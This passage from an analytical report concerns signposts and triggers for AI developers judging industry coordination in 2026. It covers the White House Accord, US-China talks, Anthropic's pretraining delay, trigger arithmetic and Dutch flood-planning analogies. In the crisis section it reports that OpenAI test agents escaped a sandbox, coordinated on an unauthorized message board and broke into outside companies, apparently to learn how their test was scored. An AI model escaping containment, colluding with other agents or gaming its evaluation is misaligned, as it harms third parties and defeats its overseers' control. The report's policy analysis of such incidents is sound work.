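A signpost also has to be hard to fake, because a rival may know what a developer is watching. If the developer announces that it will hold back once its rivals have hired safety auditors, a rival can hire one and otherwise carry on as before. Signposts are therefore better if they would do some good even when a rival produces them for show. For example, an auditor who can see everything and publish the findings is useful whatever the company's motives.

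The last property is the easiest to overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would publish a statement supporting careful development in 95 percent of futures with partial coordination and 80 percent of those with weak coordination. A planner would learn almost nothing from the statement, because it is likely either way. Silence would be more informative, because it is four times as likely under weak coordination (20 percent against 5).

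Inspections tell planners more when they happen than when they don't. Suppose a company would admit a rival's inspectors in 30 percent of futures with partial coordination and 2 percent of those with weak coordination. Admitting them would then be strong evidence of partial coordination, but their absence would mean little because they would usually be absent in both cases. Planners should therefore watch for companies taking demanding steps like this one, and for companies failing to take easy ones.

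### What a signal costs the sender

A signal is most informative when sending it is harder for someone who doesn't mean it. Suppose any company gains 2 points from looking responsible. Careful and careless companies would each lose 1 point by hiring an auditor, so both hire one. Letting the auditor publish everything would lose a careful company 1 point and a careless one 5, so only the careful company agrees to it.

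| Signal | What the sender gives up | Why a sender that means to race might still send it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Almost nothing | It brings good publicity |
| Signed text | Some reputation, if it breaks its word | The wording may require very little |
| Deadlines and funding | Money, staff time and the comfort of vagueness | The sums are small next to what AI earns |
| Working verification | Some secrets, and the chance to cheat unnoticed | It may hope to hide the important work elsewhere |
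| Costly restraint | Months of progress, or sales | It may have wanted the delay for other reasons |
| Compliance under pressure | Ground that a rival is visibly taking | There is hardly any reason to |

The size of a sacrifice can be a misleading sign of coordination. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Delaying a share sale may be expensive, but it doesn't slow the development of any model. A planner should ask what the sender has given up and whether that makes anyone safer.

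### The record of 2026

Governments showed little sign of coordinating at the start of 2026. In February, the American delegation to a summit in India spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk notes that the summit's declaration stressed voluntary measures led by industry, whereas the one that 28 signatories made at Bletchley in Britain in 2023 focused heavily on safety.

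Governments can also reach AI agreements that have nothing to do with restraint. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from the G20, which includes both the United States and China, opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. Counting signatures on AI agreements would therefore be a poor way to measure coordination on safety.

#### The employees' letter

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signers included senior executives. Within days, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

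AI companies compete hard for researchers, so the letter matters to a chief executive who is considering a slowdown but worries that staff would object. It is weaker evidence that anyone will slow down. People can ask for a way to slow down while still working at full speed, and OpenAI responded that pacing would be needed "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Pachocki soon went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at top speed for much longer, and as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

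The industry was also divided over what to restrict. Shortly before the July letter, Anthropic had not signed another letter defending open models. If "Pacing the Frontier" began real coordination, money and staff should follow, such as a government budget for inspection technology or company engineers on loan to the office that builds it.

#### Amodei's call and his rivals' support

In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

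1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The others depend on people it doesn't control.

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their support is more interesting than the call itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept every company in its place would suit the leader, but a company that was behind would give up its chance to catch up.

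But chief executives give up nothing by praising an essay. Amodei also argues that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage, which makes his proposal easier to support and therefore makes that support less informative. He says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's help. If the chief executives were serious, they could jointly ask the government for permission to agree on a limit. Outsiders could easily see such a request, and it would be hard to fake because the executives would have to specify the limit.

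#### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it asks for:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
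- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The Accord shows that fierce competitors will sign the same document when a president asks them to. Its participants include one country's government and most of its leading developers, which fits partial coordination on the scale of weak, partial and strong. But the Accord doesn't require anyone to hold back a model, and the lowest rating on any criterion determines the overall level, so coordination remains weak.

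The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The wording about the board committee is looser, as the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to have" it meet by the same day. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

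These dates are useful mainly because a missed deadline would suggest that even undemanding promises don't hold. Meeting them in January would be weak evidence of rising coordination, since a company can do so without delaying a model by a day, and Anthropic had already begun working with outside evaluators. It would be much stronger evidence if an auditor published a serious criticism and the company held back a model until it had dealt with the problem.

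Signals from the task force are mixed. In October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) had described a different purpose. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its conclusions should arrive early in 2027.

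The Accord leaves open whether its measures should become law. Amodei called it "a start", while Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. A recommendation to legislate would support Amodei's reading.

#### Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a summit in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned follow-up as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration. Xi visited Washington in September, and the American side then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

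In November, the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

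The meetings show that the governments will talk about AI while competing over it, and the incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But neither government has accepted a public limit on what its companies may build. Each can also describe the talks at home however it likes. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If the Chinese government also sees the invitation as a sign of weakness, it may wait for a better offer.

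If coordination were real, both governments would publish an identically worded text. It would also need the constant contact between officials that Kokotajlo envisions. According to the CSIS analysis *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, the presidents were expected to meet four times in 2026. The May, September and November meetings account for three of the four, so a planner may not have to wait long for the next piece of evidence.

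#### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

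The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, so it can't govern a race in which all of them take part. Their absence reveals less about their intentions. A company might dislike the wording or not want to annoy the White House, and Google and Meta had signed the Accord six weeks before.

The Call's promise to share alerts is its most useful signpost. If a signatory has a serious incident and the others receive a warning in time to check their own systems, the Call has produced coordination that the Accord's dates don't require. The Call isn't working if they hear of the incident from a journalist instead.

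#### Anthropic's six-week delay

The year's clearest example of costly restraint came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

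Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has a small direct effect. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and its competitors haven't stopped. If the same ratio held for longer delays, which it may not, Anthropic would have to hold off pretraining for 14 to 21 months to postpone dangerous capabilities by one month.

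The delay matters more as a signpost than for the two or three days themselves. It shows that Anthropic, a leading company, will give up some time without a promise from its rivals, even though its written policy did not commit it to do so when competitors are close behind. It doesn't show that Anthropic would wait six months, or that anyone will join in.

Events in January will provide some of the missing evidence. If coordination is growing, OpenAI or Google DeepMind should announce a comparable delay before Anthropic starts training again. A rival releasing a much stronger model in the meantime would be a harder test. If Anthropic still waited until it had finished its security work, it would be complying under pressure, which did not clearly happen in any of the 2026 events described so far.

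### How hard coordination will be

Besides goodwill, a planner needs to track how many developers can build dangerous systems and how easily they can do so in secret. Restraint gets harder to arrange as either increases.

A useful measure is how far *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag from benchmark scores on December 3. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

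Suppose the leading closed developers agreed to pause for six months. If open-weight developers were three months behind and kept up their pace, then halfway through the pause anyone could download a model as good as the best public ones at its start. For the remaining three months, the pause would hold back its members while outsiders moved ahead. If the lag were nine months, the pause would end before the open-weight developers caught up. In practice, a pause would probably slow them too, because some of them train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models.

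The lag also depends on the ability in question. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). A planner mainly worried about hacking should use that figure, although it dates from October.

Both figures can mislead when companies start to show restraint. Raschka compares open models with closed ones that the public can use. If the leading companies withhold their best models, as Anthropic began to do in November, the measured lag shrinks even though open models have not improved faster. A planner who watched only this lag could conclude that coordination was becoming hopeless when it was starting to happen.

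The number of developers near the front depends on how far behind the leaders a planner is willing to count. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Counting every developer within about six months of them adds at least Amazon and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, neither of which signed the Accord. An agreement should cover every developer that could reach a dangerous level while the agreement is in force, so a longer agreement has to cover more developers.

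Whether governments can verify the use of computing power will matter just as much. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog *Continuations*, suggests a simple limit, under which the United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. Large sites need power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide, and Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the sites' capacity.

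The proposal is based on the argument that self-improving AI will need enormous amounts of new capacity. If developers can build it with the chips they already have, a cap on new buildings would come too late. The cap also wouldn't show how the chips are being used. The most informative development would be a joint trial in which each country estimates the computing power at a site the other has declared, then compares its estimate with the records. A successful trial would show that the method works and that both governments were willing to use it.

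### Whether a crisis brings coordination

Chatham House argues that rapid progress on AI agreements may need a crisis. This idea gives some comfort to many people who expect little from diplomacy, and there was a chance to test it in 2026.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored.

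OpenAI reacted quickly to the break-in. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced the company to pause training. The pause was costly restraint, but it was an emergency measure by the company that had the accident. The employees' letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the break-in. In September, Amodei gave the break-in as one of two reasons for his call, along with AI's growing ability to speed up AI research. Ten weeks after the disclosure, the Accord asked companies to make sure their models don't hack systems in unintended ways.

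That is a lot of activity for an incident that, as Amodei says, hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The Accord's outside auditors also resemble the evaluators he had proposed about two weeks earlier, so having a proposal ready may have helped.

But most of what followed belongs in the half of the table listing signals that are easy to send. The White House responded to what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet by making self-regulation official. The pressure that carried a legal threat came from a state, when California sued OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

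The response was also slow compared with the danger Amodei describes. In September he feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, within 6 to 12 months, or as early as March 2027. The first deadline for hiring an auditor falls more than five months after OpenAI revealed the break-in, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

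The crisis also doesn't explain the talks with China. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start them, and reports of a September meeting appeared on July 21, the same day OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. In the fictional *Diplomacy* scenario, an escaped AI leads the two countries to ban the release of more capable models. The real break-in led to no such agreement, although it may have made the talks somewhat more urgent.

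A weaker version of Chatham House's claim still holds. A crisis can get rivals negotiating within weeks, but what they sign depends on who is in power and what they already wanted. This crisis may have been too small to bear out the stronger claim, but a larger one could just as easily drive countries apart. If American AI agents shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might ask for inspections, or treat the failure as an attack and speed up its own programme. A developer that counts on a disaster to produce an agreement also needs that disaster to do enough damage to frighten people and still leave time to act.

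For a planner, the response to an incident is therefore a better signpost than the incident itself. The number of reported incidents is especially hard to interpret. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. The rising count could mean that models were becoming more dangerous or that companies were becoming more honest, and a falling count could mean that companies had stopped reporting incidents. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the agents began hacking outside systems, but outsiders couldn't have seen that signpost.

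What other companies do in the first month after an incident is a useful signpost of coordination. They might pause similar tests until they have checked their own barriers, let the same investigators in, or share the technical details with competitors. If they only issue statements, the incident hasn't changed coordination much.

### Ten signposts

A small team can follow about ten signposts. The intervals below are suggestions, and a planner should shorten them if AI progress speeds up.

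| Signpost | Where to look | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies meet the Accord's deadlines | White House and company announcements | December 31, January 31, then quarterly | Meeting them requires no restraint |
| An auditor publishes criticism and the company acts on it | Reports by auditors and evaluators such as METR | Quarterly | Companies may limit what auditors can see or publish |
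| Rivals match a delay | Company announcements and release dates | Monthly | A delay may have technical or commercial causes |
| A company keeps a safety promise while a rival overtakes it | Company policies and risk reports | At every major release | It happens rarely and may come too late |
| The government turns voluntary measures into law | The task force's report, bills in Congress | Monthly | Governments may not enforce the law |
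| The US and China publish a shared text or use their incident channel | Both governments' own statements | After every leaders' meeting | They may use the channel in secret |
| Companies change their practices after an incident | Incident reports and outside investigations | One month after each serious incident | Outsiders see only what companies disclose |
| More developers come within six months of the best models | Benchmark comparisons | Quarterly | Unreleased models don't appear |
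| The open-weight lag grows or shrinks | Raschka, Epoch AI | Monthly | It shrinks on paper when leaders withhold models |
| Governments test ways to verify computing power | Official announcements, technical reports | Every six months | A trial at a declared site can't find a hidden one |

Several of these signposts can move together for the same reason. The Accord's deadlines, the push for legislation and the talks with China all depend heavily on one president, so good news on all three in the same month is weaker evidence than three independent signs would be. A matching delay at OpenAI and a successful inspection trial would be less likely to share a cause. A planner with time to follow only a few signposts should choose ones that the president couldn't reverse with a change of mind.

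## Setting the triggers for a change of plan

A developer that tracks signposts must also decide which reading would make it change its plan. An early trigger leaves plenty of time to act but may rest on thin evidence, while a later one has better support but may leave too little time to prepare the new plan. The developer should therefore first work out how late a signal can come and still leave enough time to prepare, then judge how far it can trust the evidence available by that date.

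### The last useful date for a signal

The planner counts back from the date when a measure has to be working:

latest date for the signal = date needed − set-up time − decision time − reporting delay

Suppose that by month 24 a developer will need equipment to check its rivals' compliance. News of what rivals are doing takes 3 months to arrive, the companies involved take 4 months to decide, and the equipment takes 12 months to build and install. The signal must come by month 5 so that the developer hears about it by month 8, the companies decide by month 12, and the equipment works by month 24.

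Suppose AI progress runs twice as fast, so the developer needs the equipment in month 12. The same calculation gives 12 − 19 = −7, which means the signal had to come seven months before planning began. Even if the developer needs it in month 18, halfway between the two dates, the signal had to come one month before planning began.

No trigger can help with a measure like this, so the developer has to start without one. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, similarly conclude that waiting for a signal before starting work on flood defences may be too risky if the work takes a long time and being late would be disastrous.

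A developer can start some of the work early and leave the rest until later. Suppose design and testing take the first 9 of the 12 months and installation takes the last 3. If the developer begins design now, the calculation for installation is 12 − 3 − 4 − 3 = 2, which leaves two months in which a signal could still come in time. Meanwhile, the developer has committed itself only to design and testing, the cheaper part. This is another reason to treat research on verification as a fixed commitment and installation as a conditional one.

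The reporting delay is easy to underestimate. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows each report to describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A change the day after that date may not appear in a risk report for about seven months. In the first example, a seven-month delay would move the deadline from month 5 to month 1. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis if it concludes that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but the 30-day deadline for that analysis starts only when it reaches that conclusion.

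### How much a signal should change the plan

In the simplified example with only weak and strong coordination, the mixed plan had the best expected score when the chance of strong coordination was between 25 and 60 percent. Suppose the developer puts that chance at 40 percent and is watching for a rival to delay a training run by at least six weeks. It expects such a delay in 70 percent of futures with strong coordination and 20 percent of those with weak coordination.

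It helps to imagine 100 futures, 40 with strong coordination and 60 with weak:

| | Strong | Weak | Total | Chance of strong coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival delays | 28 | 12 | 40 | 28/40 = 70% |
| Rival doesn't delay | 12 | 48 | 60 | 12/60 = 20% |

If the rival delays, the estimate rises above 60 percent and the developer should move to the agreement plan. If it doesn't, the estimate falls below 25 percent and the developer should go alone. Because either result changes the plan, this signpost can serve as a trigger.

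A public declaration in favour of restraint is much weaker evidence. Suppose a rival would make one in 90 percent of futures with strong coordination and 70 percent of those with weak coordination. It then does so in 36 + 42 = 78 of the 100 futures, and the estimated chance of strong coordination rises only to 36/78, or 46 percent, so the developer stays with the mixed plan. If the rival refuses, the estimate drops to 4/22, or 18 percent, and the developer should go alone. So only a rival's refusal to make the declaration can work as a trigger.

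A planner can check any proposed trigger in the same way before adopting it. Starting from 40 percent, an event lifts the estimate above 60 percent only if it is more than 2.25 times as likely under strong coordination as under weak coordination. It lowers the estimate below 25 percent only if it is less than half as likely. The rival's delay is 3.5 times as likely under strong coordination as under weak, but the declaration is only about 1.3 times as likely.

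These limits depend on the starting estimate, which is a problem when people disagree about that estimate. Two advisers who put the chance of strong coordination at 30 and 55 percent both support the mixed plan today. If a rival delays, their estimates rise to 60 percent, exactly at the upper limit, and 81 percent. If no delay comes, their estimates fall to 14 and 31 percent, so the first wants to go alone and the second wants to keep the mixed plan. They should agree on what to do in each case before either knows whose preference the evidence will favour.

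Another danger is counting the same evidence twice. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the estimate from 70 to 89 percent. But if the second signal is a government praising the delay that the developer already knows about, the estimate should stay at 70. Haasnoot and her co-authors warn water planners to correct for such overlaps.

#### What the signal is worth

With a 40 percent chance of strong coordination, the mixed plan's expected score is 55 + 30 × 0.4 = 67. If the developer can wait for the signal and then choose, it does slightly better:

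| | Chance | Best plan | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival delays | 40% | Agreement | 40 + 55 × 0.7 = 78.5 |
| Rival doesn't delay | 60% | Go-alone | 60 + 10 × 0.2 = 62 |

The average is 0.4 × 78.5 + 0.6 × 62 = 68.6, a gain of 1.6 points. A developer that could foresee the level of coordination perfectly would score 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74, a gain of 7. The declaration raises the expected score by only 0.3.

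A gain of 1.6 points is small for such an informative signal, and the disruption of changing plans could easily cancel it. After a delay, the agreement plan is 2.5 points better than the mixed plan. Without a delay, going alone is only 1 point better. If every change of plan loses 2 points through wasted time and confusion, the developer should move to the agreement plan after a delay but otherwise keep the mixed plan. The signal then adds just 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. If each change loses more than 2.5 points, the developer should ignore the signal.

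Much of the benefit of adaptive planning depends on making plans easy to change, for instance by keeping a small diplomatic team while acting alone. This also shortens the set-up time in the timing formula.

### False alarms and missed signals

The signal is worth so little because it is sometimes wrong. In 12 of the 100 futures there is a *false alarm*: the rival delays although coordination is weak, perhaps because its chips arrived late. The developer then adopts the agreement plan and scores 40, when the mixed plan would have scored 55. In another 12 futures there is a *missed signal*: coordination is strong, but the rival has no occasion to delay. The developer then goes alone and scores 70 instead of 85. Averaged over all 100 futures, acting on correct signals gains 5.2 points compared with staying on the mixed plan, and these mistakes lose 3.6.

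The developer can trade one error for the other by moving the trigger. Suppose it asks for a shorter or longer delay, with these invented chances:

| The rival must delay by at least | False alarm, if coordination is weak | Missed signal, if coordination is strong | Estimate if the rival does | Estimate if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 60% | 10% | 50% | 14% | 67.6 |
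| 6 weeks | 20% | 30% | 70% | 20% | 68.6 |
| 12 weeks | 4% | 70% | 83% | 33% | 67.8 |

A two-week delay is so common that it never justifies the agreement plan, though its absence is a good reason to go alone. A twelve-week delay is convincing but rare, so its absence is only weak evidence. Six weeks is the best trigger with these scores, but twelve would be better if a false alarm led to a catastrophe instead of a 15-point loss.

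Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, tested triggers this way for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam that protects part of the Netherlands from the sea. In their plan, the government raises the dam if the yearly chance of failure exceeds 1 in 5,000. If the chance falls below 1 in 12,000, the government replaces part of the dam's outer core with natural defences that have more value for wildlife and recreation.

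The average rate of sea-level rise was an excellent signpost for a faster-rising sea but nearly useless for detecting stronger storms, which could endanger the dam just as much. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, could detect both. A trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres minimised the combined expected losses from false alarms and missed signals.

Falling danger was harder to detect, and no trigger on that signpost kept both errors low. Adding records from four neighbouring measuring stations helped, but a real risk of error remained. An AI developer may face a similar problem when judging whether rivals have become safe enough to trust, and the Dutch approach of combining several sources is worth copying.

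If no trigger keeps both errors low, Raso and colleagues suggest that a fixed, robust plan may be better than an adaptive one. In the developer's example, for instance, a signal might appear in 50 percent of futures with strong coordination and 35 percent of those with weak coordination. The estimated chance of strong coordination would then be 49 percent if the signal appears and 34 percent if it doesn't. The mixed plan is best at both estimates, so the developer gains nothing by watching for the signal.

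Raso and his co-authors also call the choice of trigger partly political, because different errors harm different people. A company that misses a signal and goes it alone loses a chance to share the burden of safety with its rivals. If it trusts a rival because of a false signal, the public bears much of the danger. A government may therefore want a company to demand stronger evidence than the company would choose for itself before relying on an agreement.

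### A gap between the triggers

A thermostat that switched at exactly 20 degrees would turn the heating on and off all day, so manufacturers build in a gap. The heating might come on at 19 and go off at 21.

A developer needs a similar gap. If it changed plans whenever its estimate crossed 60 percent, estimates of 58, 62 and 57 percent in successive months would make it adopt the agreement plan and drop it a month later. Its staff would keep moving between teams, and its partners would learn not to rely on it.

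The more points a change of plan loses, the wider the gap between the two triggers should be. At an estimate *p*, the agreement plan scores 25*p* − 15 points more than the mixed plan. If a change loses 2.5 points, moving from the mixed plan to the agreement plan is worthwhile when the estimate is above 70 percent, and moving back is worthwhile when it is below 50 percent. Between going alone and the mixed plan, the corresponding figures are about 38 and 12 percent. The gap should be wider still if the developer expects its estimate to keep going up and down, since it may lose points again by changing back.

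It also helps if the developer checks the signpost twice, a month apart, and acts only if the signal appears both times. If the readings are independent, false alarms fall from 20 to 4 percent, while missed signals rise from 30 to 51 percent. The best expected score is still 68.6, because the drop in false alarms roughly offsets the rise in missed signals. But the developer now changes plans in only 22 percent of futures, rather than in all of them, one way or the other. The real improvement would be smaller, because a rival's behaviour in one month is rarely independent of its behaviour in the next.

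The second reading adds a month to the reporting delay, which moves the deadline in the first timing example from month 5 to month 4. A developer that depends on an agreement shouldn't wait the extra month if inspectors find a rival secretly training a dangerous model. The gap and the second reading are for ambiguous evidence, and a planner can list the few events that are clear enough to act on at once.

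### What water planners learned about late signals

The Dutch Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and droughts, has a group of ten experts who watch for signs that its plan needs to change. To find out when such signs would appear, researchers simulated many possible weather records in a world that warms by 4 degrees by 2100. They ran a statistical test on each record, year by year, to see when it would detect the change.

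In half of the simulated records, the test detected worsening summer drought between about 2025 and 2035. It would detect lower average summer river flow between about 2035 and 2045. Large flood defences can take 20 to 30 years to put in place. A government that waited for a signal in 2040 before starting one would not have it until 2060 to 2070, even if it decided immediately.

Floods are worse signposts, because extreme river flows are rare and a trend in them takes a long record to detect. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend watching something related that happens more often. Average summer flow can stand in for floods, since the climate scenario that lowers it also raises the winter peaks. Similarly, alarms that a storm barrier may have to close are more frequent than actual closures, so a rise in alarms is likely to show up earlier. For an AI agreement, the equivalent of alarms would be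 late inspections and disputed exceptions, which are worth watching because it may be too late to prepare by the time a country withdraws.

Signposts close to the cause of a change tend to move first, but officials find signposts close to the damage more convincing. For instance, global sea level gives an earlier signal than sea level on the Dutch coast, but a Dutch minister may care more about the level on the coast. A planner probably needs both kinds, and *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* adds that the set should be complete but no larger than necessary.

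The Delta Programme's researchers also suggest requiring stronger evidence for larger responses. They would count a trend as a strong signal if the test had less than a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and as a weak signal if the chance were as high as 25 percent. A weak signal may justify research or preparation, while a large investment usually needs a strong one. When the experts saw signs that the sea might rise faster than the plan assumed, the programme commissioned more research and did not change the construction schedule.

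This approach eases the conflict between acting early and acting on good evidence. An AI developer could start designing verification equipment when its estimated probability of strong coordination passes 45 percent, but wait until the estimate reaches 70 percent before moving its staff to the agreement plan. If the first signal was a false alarm, the developer has wasted only some design work.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

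One well-documented trigger in AI policy is Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up. The company worded the threshold three different ways in 2026, then announced in November that it had met the threshold.

On February 10, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older version of this trigger, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Responding this way is sensible when it is hard to tell whether a trigger has been crossed, provided that the response takes as little work as writing a report.

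Two weeks later came the new policy. Anthropic has since changed its wording of this threshold twice:

| Version | When Anthropic considers the threshold met |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 24 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.1, April 2 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI |
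| 3.4, July 8 | As in April, except that progress must also be twice the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over an extended period without much help from AI |

In the April and July versions, a doubling counts if Anthropic expects it but has not yet observed it. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, so hiring more people or buying more chips isn't enough.

#### Why the wording changed

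Readers had noticed that the February version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), could refer to a doubling of either AI progress or researchers' productivity. The two can differ widely. If AI doubled what each researcher got done but the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same, progress might speed up by only, say, 40 percent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the first meaning and gives an example. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in the combined effect of computing power and better methods, a year at double speed brings two such increases, or 81-fold.

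The July revision dealt with a less obvious problem: the April threshold could be met without progress speeding up. Suppose the fastest sustained pace before AI helped was 10 units of progress a year. Growth in computing power then slows, and without AI's help the pace would fall to 5, but AI keeps it at 10. Under the April wording the threshold is met, because 10 is twice 5, even though governments have as much time to respond as before. The July wording also compares the present pace with the earlier one. Both are 10, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

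Both revisions have good reasons behind them, and Anthropic logged them publicly. But the July change also made the threshold harder to meet. The April version required only that continuing the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, while the July version required that this seem likely. The new version took effect a week before July 15, the date of the models that the August risk report assessed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid a result, and it declared the stricter threshold met four months later. Still, an outsider can't easily distinguish a clarification from a convenient change when the quantity is already close to the threshold. A company that revises a trigger could remove much of the doubt by publishing whether its latest data meet the trigger under the old and new wordings.

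#### Reading a number close to the line

Better wording did not make the pace of research easier to measure. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey whose respondents were too few and questions too coarse to show much about the risk.

Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

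METR then made its own estimate with access to confidential data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the result at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That may well be right, but the range is too wide to tell whether the true figure is above or below two. The estimate does show fairly clearly that research has sped up.

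Anthropic could therefore have used the Dutch approach, starting preparations when the top of the range passed two and the full response when the central estimate did. Its policy says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder precautions, may be sensible. Version 3.4 of the policy still has no such thresholds for automated research.

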